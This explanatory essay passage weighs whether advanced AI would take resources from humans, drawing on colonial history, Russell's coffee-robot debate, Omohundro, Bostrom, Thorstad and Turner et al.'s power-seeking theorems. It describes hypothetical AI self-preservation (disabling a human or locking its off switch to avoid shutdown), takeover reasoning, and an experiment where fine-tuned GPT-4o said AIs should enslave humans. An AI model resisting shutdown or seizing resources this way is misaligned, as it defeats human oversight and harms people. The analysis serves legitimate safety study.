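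*From Moral Condemnation to Economic Strategies* (Santin, 2014) describes how abolitionists turned from moral arguments against the slave trade to economic ones. In 1806 Parliament barred British traders from supplying captives to foreign colonies, and supporters presented the law as a way to hurt France in wartime. Moral conviction was even less necessary for Denmark's earlier ban, because the trade mattered little to the Danish economy, Denmark's African forts were expensive, and officials expected the larger powers to abolish the trade soon and force Denmark to follow.

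But interest alone doesn't explain the patrols well. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the economists Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported them mainly because they morally opposed the trade. The navy kept ships off West Africa even during the Crimean War, when it had other uses for them. Final values can evidently override gain, at least when the people who hold those values pay only part of the cost. Like frontier wars for American taxpayers, the patrols cost each British taxpayer little.

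Moral aims did not always keep Britain from taking territory. In 1851 its navy bombarded Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, and installed a ruler who promised to end the slave trade there. Ten years later Britain annexed the town, again citing the slave trade, although it also wanted the port's commerce. Control was useful even to people who wanted to end the slave trade. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* argues that later writers have mythologized Britain's campaign against the trade, and that its record should make liberals use force more sparingly.

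The end of the European empires after 1945 is harder to credit to conscience, because many other things changed at once. Nationalist movements made colonies harder to hold. France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria and left both. The Dutch gave up Indonesia after four years of fighting and an American threat to withhold aid. Europeans could also buy rubber and oil without ruling the places that produced them. In 1957 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asked for a profit-and-loss account of each colony, and his officials found the economic arguments for staying and leaving about evenly balanced.

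Losses to the treasury can't be the whole explanation, though. Candela and Geloso note that even eighteenth-century colonies cost their home governments more than they brought in, yet those governments kept them. Portugal, one of the poorest colonial powers, fought in three African colonies until its own officers overthrew the government in 1974. Opinion about empire had changed in much of Europe, but m is hard to separate from c here, because a public that minds the killing also makes a war more expensive to fight.

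### An agent that is indifferent to where people live

An AI system able to take what people own would face a similar choice. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this choice mathematically for an agent that doesn't care about the place where people live.

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent takes an action in every region. Actions can use up resources or produce them, and the agent can spend what it gains from one region in any other. The agent scores each region by its final state, adds the scores, and chooses the plan with the highest total. If it gives every possible state of a region the same score, it is indifferent to that region.

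Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan within one region a "cheap lunch" if it produces something new and gives back whatever it borrowed, as a solar panel returns the energy used to make it. Suppose people live in a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the agent is indifferent to that region. If resources from there would let the agent do better overall in the other regions than it ever could without them, every one of its best plans takes something from that region.

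Any plan that leaves h alone scores at most u elsewhere, while the plan that uses h scores more than u. The score for h is the same either way, so leaving h alone can't be best.

The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about what happens in h. If events in h can change its score by at most Δu, the agent still takes from h whenever doing so would raise the total elsewhere above u + Δu. Δu corresponds roughly to m in the settler's choice.

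Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells marked 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell for one unit of energy and spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose h has four cells and the rest of the universe has four 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it can burn two of its own cells to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all of h, it can turn all four of its own cells into 1s.

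An agent that cares about h won't necessarily preserve it. If the agent also wants 1s in h, it will turn nearly every cell there into a 1 or burn it. Residents whose favorite pattern was 0110 lose it whether or not the agent cares about h. They need an agent that cares about what they care about, which requires much more than an interest in them.

The agent in this model has no appetites, so the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's objection that evolution gave people their drives for dominance doesn't apply to it. But its situation is unusually favorable to taking. It knows exactly what each action will do, so it can't lose a battle (p = 1). A cheap lunch returns at least the resources it uses (c = 0), and the agent is indifferent to the people in h (m = 0). The settler's inequality then reduces to t > 0, so the agent would rather take than pay any price.

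The model also assumes that the agent finds the best plan, however complicated, and that it stands outside the universe, so nobody can damage it unless the modeler adds a special rule. Other agents appear only as part of how a region responds. The agent scores only the final state, so it can't refuse to steal simply because stealing is wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model is simple and doesn't show when a real system with limited abilities would start to behave this way. They also accept that the agent would trade as long as it gained more from trade than from force, but they think this is reasonable to expect only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The philosopher Christian Tarsney likewise ties the danger to near-absolute power, and David Thorstad points out that people can find money useful without ever robbing a bank.

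### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some people think that agents with different goals usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other, and that conquest and other catastrophes are rare. People could wipe out bees but protect them because bees pollinate crops. Divers avoid jellyfish because hunting them all down would waste effort. People rarely think about plankton. Even criminal gangs often divide up a city when neither can easily destroy the other. On this view, greater ability doesn't change the odds, because an AI clever enough to destroy humanity easily could also easily avoid it or cooperate with it.

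Counting relationships this way makes the world look safer than it is for anyone who owns something valuable. People are indifferent to most plankton because plankton have nothing they want. People were also indifferent to the rainforest animals that lost their homes to cattle ranches, but that did not protect the animals. The relevant comparison is with creatures that occupy something useful to a stronger party, and those have fared much worse.

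The point about ability is also only partly right. A more capable agent may find cooperation easier, but cooperating still means leaving people a share. As p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, only m still counts against taking. Beekeepers, for example, take the honey and decide for themselves how much to leave in the hive.

Avoidance is more plausible if the agent can get what it needs elsewhere. An AI might find it easier to collect sunlight in space than to fight over power stations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that it could do both, and that it would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. This is true of an agent that can always use more. But an agent with a limited goal, like the neighbor who stops at eight loads of firewood, may reach its best possible outcome without touching anyone's land. Under the theorem, it then has no reason either to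 take anything or to hold back.

The toy models also leave out any further losses for a taker who fails. The settler in the first example lost only the land and the cost of the war. An AI that failed could also be shut down or retrained by its makers, and it would then lose whatever it could have gained by cooperating. Suppose it would lose a further 1,000 if defeated. With a 95% chance of winning, a fighting cost of 5 and a prize of 100, seizure is now worth 40 on average, while buying at 40 is worth 60. Even a small chance of failure can make trade the better choice, as long as people are still able to shut down or retrain the AI.

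## The objection that AI is being given human appetites

Comparing what an agent would lose by fighting and by trading predicts what it will do only if it has some use for what people own. Many critics doubt that a machine would want those things. They say that people who predict an AI conquest attribute to machines drives that evolution gave to humans. This is the projection objection, a form of the charge of anthropomorphism, or treating something nonhuman as though it had a human mind.

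Pinker had the colonial comparison in view when he wrote about conquistadors. In Popular Science he describes the reasoning he rejects: humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals, technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, and so a superintelligent AI would do the same to us. He thinks this makes about as much sense as worrying that jets, having outflown eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. His objection runs roughly as follows:

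1. Intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and it does not supply any goals.
2. In humans, intelligence comes bundled with evolved drives to dominate rivals and amass resources.
3. AI systems are products of design and not of evolution, so they will lack those drives unless somebody puts them in.
4. Conquests by humans therefore predict nothing about AI.

Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive for domination any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Pinker (2015) had already complained in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that AI dystopias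 project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

The elephants are good evidence that an animal can be clever without being domineering. But LeCun and Zador also explain that the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Dominance appears where it is beneficial, so it still matters whether a machine would ever benefit from it.

### What Bostrom and Pinker agree about

Both sides agree that intelligence supplies no goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a version of this claim the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom also warns against anthropomorphism at least as strongly as Pinker does. He writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but are close neighbors in the space of all possible minds. He borrows another example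 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, also an early writer on AI risk. Old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant insect would find the women attractive because the artist did.

Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien. An alien would probably care about food, injury and its young, because it would have evolved. An AI might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and he expects such a goal to be easier to build into a machine than human values.

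Pinker's example of an unambitious intelligence is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that happily barbecues itself for people to eat. Bostrom can accept that someone might build a shmoo, but he and Pinker disagree about what the other possible goals would lead to. The sand-counter doesn't want to rule anyone, but it can use sensors and computers, and the people on the beach keep moving the sand. Pinker has therefore ruled out one way intelligence could lead to conquest, by bringing ambition with it, but instrumental convergence is a different way.

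The premise about design has the same gap. LeCun and Zador say that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, which is true, but an evolved instinct need not be the only reason to stay alive. A courier born without a fear of death would still look both ways before crossing the road if she cared about delivering the parcel.

The field's vocabulary has made this harder to see. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote the pioneering papers on convergence, called these tendencies the "basic drives" of AI systems. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He points out that nobody says people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although people with all sorts of final goals do it to avoid trouble. An AI could likewise seek resources without craving them, so looking for such a craving inside it could be pointless.

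Bostrom largely accepts the premise about humans too. He writes that people gather far more than their bodies need, partly for comfort but largely to gain status, mates, friends and influence. Fewer do it for altruistic or other expensive aims. But he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that a machine without these social motives would settle for a modest computer, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use everything outside it for defenses and extra computing. He allows that an agent without easy ways of getting resources, or one facing rivals of similar power, might not seek more.

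This is awkward for people who use the colonial analogy to support Bostrom, because the more of colonial history we attribute to the pursuit of status, the less of it is left to illustrate instrumental convergence. If Hernando de Soto went to Florida to match Cortés, for example, his expedition does not illustrate the reasoning that Bostrom expects from machines.

Another reply to the premise about design is that AI systems may come to evolve after all. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will select for selfish systems, because those that are good at spreading will become more common. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agrees that the crucial question about a superhuman computer is whether natural selection produced it, but thinks the answer is reassuring. In a longer article, also called *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich compare AI development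 to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can choose docility. They concede that superintelligent AIs could pose a grave danger if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision, so their reassurance depends on people keeping control of the breeding.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun posted the Scientific American article on Facebook, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

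Russell modeled this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses actions one step at a time, the actions change its situation, and some situations carry a reward. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, nothing else is worth anything, and there is a 1% chance of the human switching the robot off on the way. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves her alone, but gets 1 if it presses the button. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, and still would if the chance were one in a million. Russell stressed that the problem contains no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

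The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on what else we put into the problem. The table shows the robot's expected score for each possible action.

| Version of the problem | Leave her alone | Press the button | Lock the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 0.99 | 1.00 | Not possible |
| Pressing brings a 5% risk of fatal retaliation | 0.99 | 0.95 | Not possible |
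| The robot loses 0.50 for harming her | 0.99 | 0.50 | Not possible |
| Same penalty, but the switch has a lock | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Zador argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, because others may retaliate or build protector robots. LeCun proposed the penalty as one of the "safeguard terms" that any sensible designer would include. Both changes make the robot leave her alone. The lock is a milder version of another suggestion from Zador, who said that an omnipotent robot could put a forcefield around its off switch and would not need to kill anyone. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. The penalty for harming people doesn't stop the robot from locking its switch, because doing so harms nobody directly.

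LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, so you can then turn it off. That is right for a single cup, but few people would buy a robot to make only one. Suppose instead that it must bring a cup every day for a year, and each day there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off for good before it delivers. If the robot leaves her alone, it can expect to deliver about 96 cups, while pressing the button on the first morning gets it all 365. A penalty of half a cup would no longer stop it; the penalty would have to be worth about 270 cups. Even with a 5% risk that retaliation ends its career that morning, the robot can expect to deliver about 347 cups if it presses the button.

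### Which replies are about motive

Most of LeCun's replies to Russell accept that a badly designed machine would behave badly. He said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. He wanted a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected behavior appeared, much as education and law do for people. If that failed, he thought a second machine built only to neutralize the first would win. He also argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are vulnerable to viruses.

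These arguments do not support the projection objection, though they may give good grounds to expect safe machines. An AI needs a safeguard against disabling people only if it would otherwise have some reason to disable them. By asking for safeguards, LeCun accepts that a dangerous tendency can appear without anyone building it in.

Pinker makes similar arguments about design. In 2015 he expected roboticists to use the same common sense that went into table saws and food processors. In 2018 he added that people gifted enough to build an omnipotent AI would not be moronic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand its instructions. This last argument doesn't address the worry, because a machine can understand an instruction perfectly and still pursue something else, just as a tobacco company can know that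 its customers don't want cancer and still sell them cigarettes.

Testing is a better answer, but it takes time, and Pinker assumed there would be plenty. He wrote in 2015 that AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow". But in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, pointed out that an OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

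When Russell and LeCun argued about Facebook, LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because a company with billions of users had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun found it unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and changed the objective. Both were right about the episode, but the software had no means of resisting the change, and a more capable system might.

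Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, was moderating and thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

LeCun did make one argument directly about motive, which is that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. Otherwise, he said, solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate each other. If he is right, an AI might recognize that resources would be useful but make little effort to get them. But an orangutan that lives on scattered fruit has little to gain from dominating its neighbors, and it probably cannot plan how to do it. LeCun also contradicts himself, because elsewhere in the debate he says laws keep people honest by creating the instrumental subgoal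 "don't steal". Debt gave the conquistadors a powerful reason to sail, although the desire to repay merchants is not innate. For Russell's robot, the strength of a subgoal is the amount it adds to the score, which is 0.01 for one cup and nearly 270 for a year of them.

Zador's other argument is the best version of the projection objection, because he applies it to means instead of ends. He compared the killer robot to answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. The answer is correct, but nobody would naturally reach it. He said we think of killing because it is one of the main solutions humans default to. Russell's problem does have this weakness, since he gave the robot one button and a real machine would have thousands of options, including hiding, bargaining and waiting.

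Zador added that killing is not a particularly common solution in nature, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the existence of predators. A more serious problem is that an agent can take things without killing anyone. William Penn's sons, for example, got their land by using a misleading map and three fast walkers. Removing violence from our picture of an AI takeover because it is what humans would think of therefore doesn't rule out an AI taking things by other means.

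### A portrait of the corporation

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people are projecting the behavior of technology companies onto AI, rather than primate psychology. Elon Musk had described an AI that starts with the harmless task of picking strawberries and ends by covering the world with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) replied that technology companies already behave this way. He argued that billionaires assume a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing, and that they have created "a devil in their own image". In his view, both they and their imagined machine lack insight, the ability to notice that the pursuit of a goal has gone too far. He also thought superintelligence so poorly defined that one could just as well imagine a machine that spends all its time proving theorems too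 abstract for humans to understand.

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) parodied the objection by suggesting that physicists believe in black holes because star professors like Einstein suck up all the resources around them. Anyone can find a resemblance between a theory and the people who hold it, but the resemblance is not evidence for or against the theory. He added that the fear began outside Silicon Valley, with Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time.

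Alexander is right about the logic, but Chiang's comparison undermines Pinker's. A corporation has no testosterone and no limbic system, the part of the brain that Pinker blames for our urge to dominate. If corporations selling different things still chase market share, raw materials and political influence, an entity can pursue resources without having evolved to want them. Russell used the example this way in the 2019 debate. When LeCun said that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such, Russell replied that fossil fuel companies were built to maximize profit and nobody designed them to endanger the climate.

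The comparison between corporations and AI is imperfect because people run corporations. The Dutch East India Company had no feelings of its own, but its governor-general could hate the Bandanese, and its shareholders had ordinary human uses for the dividends. A company's history can show what happens when an organization uses human appetites to pursue a narrow goal, but not what would happen if something without those appetites pursued the same goal.

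Chiang has kept to his view. In 2021 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, as Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* records. He later told Billy Perrigo of Time that a computer making itself superintelligent is an interesting story idea, but that it is jarring to hear people discuss it as something that will happen.

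### Pinker, LeCun and Bengio in 2026

Pinker has not changed his position much either. When Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns our bodies into paperclips. Two months later, his *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opened with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment" and exterminates them.

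The AI in that story has a motive closer to that of a developer clearing a building site than to that of an alpha male, and it has no interest in anyone's submission. The story may well be preposterous all the same. When Pinker appeared on a podcast a few days later, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) advertised, among other questions, whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and Bostrom would also say that it does not.

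LeCun and Bengio now disagree about whether to build machines with goals at all. At a summit in Delhi in 2026, Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a system that understands and predicts the world but has no goals or intentions of its own. Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that he likened it to the laws of physics. His proposal turns Pinker's first premise, that intelligence doesn't have to come with goals, into an engineering plan.

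LeCun is interested in machines that act. According to Fortune (2026), he said in Davos in January that he could not imagine building agentic systems without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. A machine that chooses actions by their predicted consequences needs a goal, meaning some standard for preferring one consequence to another. Russell's calculation then applies to it, and its safety depends on the safeguards. Bengio's machine would avoid this problem, but only if people just asked it questions and did not connect it to something that acts on the answers. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make that connection.

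### Motives learned from human writing

Pinker, LeCun and Bostrom all wrote as if an AI would lack human motives. The leading systems of 2026 began as models that learned to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by humans. Although the models did not evolve, they learned from the writing of people who did, and who wrote at length about ambition, envy, revenge and empire.

Bostrom noted in 2012 that a machine made from a human template might have predictable motives, because it could inherit them from the human. His example was whole brain emulation, a detailed digital copy of one person's brain, and he warned that the copying could corrupt the person's values. A language model instead learns what people write, which is a poor guide to what any one of them wants, and it can continue a miser's diary as readily as a saint's. Any human motives it inherits are likely to be patchier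 than those of an emulated person.

Some experiments suggest that AI does inherit something from humans. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples did not mention power or people. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, and some answers said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect went away when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. Later that year, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that drove the bad behavior in models with the same problem. In ordinary text, this pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters.

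A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what villains are like, and that training it to do one bad thing made it act like a villain in general. If so, a machine can acquire an appetite for conquest without evolving one or being designed to have one, a possibility the projection objection overlooks. The evidence is still limited to what models said after researchers had trained them to behave badly, and saying that AIs should rule is very different from trying to rule.

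Inherited motives also make it harder to interpret what AI systems do. Bengio told the Delhi audience that advanced systems have tried to resist shutdown in controlled experiments. A system might resist because it can't finish its task after a shutdown, like the robot with the coffee, or because nearly every character in its training text would rather not die. One way to tell these apart is to offer the system a successor that will do the job equally well. A system that resists only to get the task done should then stop resisting, while one that imitates the fear of death might not.

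If models do take on human motives, colonial history becomes more relevant to them, and so does the history of opposition to colonialism. The writing they learn from includes Las Casas's condemnations of the Spanish conquest as well as Cortés's letters justifying it.

### Whether the colonial record is too mild

A machine without human appetites might also lack human scruples. Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence would share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or indifference to wealth. He writes that if a machine cooperated only because cooperation helped it calculate digits of pi, its behavior would "instantly take a sinister turn" once destroying humanity would produce more digits. Colonizers sometimes acted on scruples, as when Britain spent decades and a good deal of money suppressing a slave trade from which it had once profited.

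Colonizers also needed people. The Spanish crown wanted Andean villagers alive to mine silver, and many conquerors stopped once they had enough tribute to live on. An AI with robots to do its work would not need to keep anyone alive for their labor, and one with an open-ended goal would never have enough to stop.

But a machine without human appetites would also lack hatred, vanity and the love of winning, which made some colonizers much worse than an indifferent agent would have been. The inequality from the settler's choice shows when each difference matters. Suppose land is worth 100 and its holders will sell it for 10. If an attacker has a 70% chance of winning and fighting costs 5, the risk and cost of fighting total 35, so an indifferent agent buys the land. A glory-seeker who values having fought at 30, win or lose, attacks instead, because the glory reduces that total to 5, which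 is less than the purchase price.

If the chance of winning rises to 95% and the cost of fighting falls to 2, the risk and cost total 7, so the indifferent agent attacks to avoid paying 10. A settler whose conscience adds 20 to the cost of attacking still buys. Predictions based on the colonial record would therefore probably overestimate the danger from an indifferent AI that could easily lose, and underestimate the danger from one that was almost certain to win.

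## What theories of power-seeking prove about taking resources

In his early papers on convergence, Stephen Omohundro argues that nearly any advanced AI would have a use for what people own. His example in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) is a robot built only to play chess. It has a reason to resist being turned off, because it would then win no more games, and a reason to break into other people's computers, because they would let it search more moves.

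In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro says that almost every goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). He adds that a system doesn't start out caring "who you hurt in getting those resources". A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways a system might get resources that others hold. It also predicts that systems will improve solar and fusion energy and waste less of what they have.

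That list includes everything from an honest bargain to a massacre, so a reason to want resources doesn't determine how an agent will get them. The method would have to depend on prices, risks and scruples, as it did for the settler. Omohundro also accepted that designers could prevent the harm. He called the tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he hoped to counteract them by building in human values.

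The argument assumes that the machine pursues its goals consistently. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and a trader could take money from him at every stop. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find and remove such flaws in itself. Bostrom is less sure that it would remove inconsistent beliefs, because they do an agent little harm if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The formal theories mostly assume consistency.

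### How far "more is better" goes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) isolates the part of the argument that is strictly true. If an agent gains new options at no cost and keeps all its old ones, then

best result with the larger set of options ≥ best result with the smaller set

An agent can do just as well without extra resources as with them. A robot that already plays perfect tic-tac-toe gains nothing from a second computer. Resources also come with drawbacks and risks.

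Bostrom argues that even an AI with a limited goal could always find a use for more resources. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then to keep checking. Each check is worth less than the one before, but an agent with no better use for the resources would continue.

This works only if the agent loses nothing it cares about by checking. If the first check leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake and the second leaves one in a million, a third can reduce that chance by at most one in a million. If the agent had to seize a power station to run the third check, with a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing its paperclips in the fight, it would do better to stop. An agent with a limited goal therefore has very little reason to fight, though it could still take something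 that nobody could defend.

### Bostrom's thesis and Thorstad's three claims

Bostrom's convergence thesis is that there are several instrumental values that, if attained, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He adds that an agent's behavior may still be hard to predict, because it might pursue these values in ways nobody has thought of.

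The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the inference in that sentence hides most of the difficulty. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates what the thesis states from what people need it to show:

- Goal Realization: some things would help an agent reach its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
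- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds for him. He also pursues money, since he hopes his employer will pay him every month. But he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization applies to one goal at a time, but an agent has many goals and may refuse to sacrifice the others for one of them. Very few people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

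The warnings about AI depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the most careful versions of those warnings, argues that it will be hard to build AI systems without harmful goals and that some systems will seek power over people. Thorstad reads both steps as relying on the idea that power is useful for almost anything.

People often try to bridge the gap by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't share Thorstad's scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. A misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe only if it gave far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or wanted something else so much that the available gains outweighed that loss.

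These two faults can lead to very different behavior. Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each factory it builds as a gain of 1. It would leave people alone if taking over gave it room for only 500 extra factories, but with the same values it would take over if that gave it room for 10,000. Years of good behavior while it had little to gain would be poor evidence of what it would do when it could gain more.

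Thorstad accepts that training can instill the wrong goal. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it began collecting keys for their own sake and ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. Mill thought people come to value money in much the same way. But Thorstad expects this to happen less in systems that have learned from a vast range of human writing. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

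That test is weak evidence because it records a model's answer about an imaginary case, and Betley and colleagues got hostile answers from the same model after training it on insecure code. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks why errors like the key collector's should grow large enough to threaten humanity. Answering him would require showing that dangerous goals are common among the goals an AI might have, and a group of researchers tried to prove something close to that.

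### A robot at a fork

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to determine whether predictions of power-seeking come from anthropomorphism, as LeCun, Zador and Pinker say, or from the structure of the problems agents face. They used Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell used for his coffee robot, but did not specify the agent's goal.

The theories start with a finite list of states, or situations, and a reward function, which scores how good each state is and serves as the agent's final goal. A discount rate, γ, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next step, and near γ = 1 it is extremely patient. An optimal policy is a plan that earns the highest total discounted reward.

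Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a closet, and the right door leads to a hallway with three rooms. The closet and the rooms each lock permanently once the robot enters. We don't know what the robot wants, so we draw the reward for each place at random, independently and from the same distribution. The robot cares about its average reward over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters.

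The robot can end up in four places, and each is equally likely to be the best one under a random goal. Three of them are behind the right door, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of these goals. If the closet stands for shutdown, those goals give the robot a reason to avoid being shut down. With 99 rooms off the hallway, 99% of goals would.

A robot that cared only about the next step would compare the closet with the hallway itself and be equally likely to prefer either.

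Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which is subtracted because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front converts the total into roughly an amount per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

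If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the closet has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. That number matches the three-in-four chance that going right is optimal, but the two are different quantities. Drawing rewards from a different range would change both power figures, but each of the four places would still be equally likely to be the best.

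*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that power in this sense is not the same as holding resources. A robot in the hallway owns nothing, and it has more power than a robot in the closet only because it can reach more places.

### What "most" means

So far we have assumed that rewards are drawn in a particular way, but nobody knows how they are drawn for real AI systems. Turner and colleagues avoid this assumption by taking any reward function and shuffling it, so that the same numbers go to different states. They then count how many of the shuffled versions favor each action, which they compare to a vote.

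Give the closet and the three rooms the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to hand out these four numbers. In six of them the closet gets the 10, and in the other eighteen one of the rooms does, so the right door wins by eighteen votes to six. (The fork and the hallway have rewards too, but these don't affect an endless average.)

The proof pairs each version in which the left door is better with one in which the right door is better. If the closet has a higher reward than every room, swapping its reward with that of the nearest room gives that room the highest reward, which makes the right door better. Each left-door version is paired with a different right-door version, so the right door is better in at least as many versions as the left. The two counts can be equal, for instance if all four rewards are the same. The same reasoning applies whenever one choice offers a relabeled copy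 of everything the other offers, with or without something extra.

So "most reward functions" means at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function you start with, and it can mean barely half. If the left door led to 50 rooms and the right door to 51, the right door would still be the better choice with random rewards, but only about 50.5% of the time.

### What they proved and what they conjectured

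Turner and colleagues proved that states offering more options, in this sense, have at least as much power under most reward functions. Keeping options open also tends to be optimal, provided the environment is symmetrical enough for one set of options to contain a copy of another. These conditions are easier to meet for agents that maximize average reward. Such agents tend to end up where there are more places to settle, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a ghost that catches the player ends the game in a single final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

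These results undermine the simplest version of the projection objection, because the preference for staying switched on appears in a model that includes no testosterone, childhood or evolutionary history.

The model contains only one agent, so it cannot show whether that agent would take resources from others, as conquerors do. In the paper's discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they do not yet understand formally "if, when, or why" power-seeking agents tend to disempower others. They also assume that the agent finds the optimal policy and observes everything it needs, while real systems learn imperfect policies and see only part of their surroundings. They expect the main conclusions to hold for such systems, but have not proved it.

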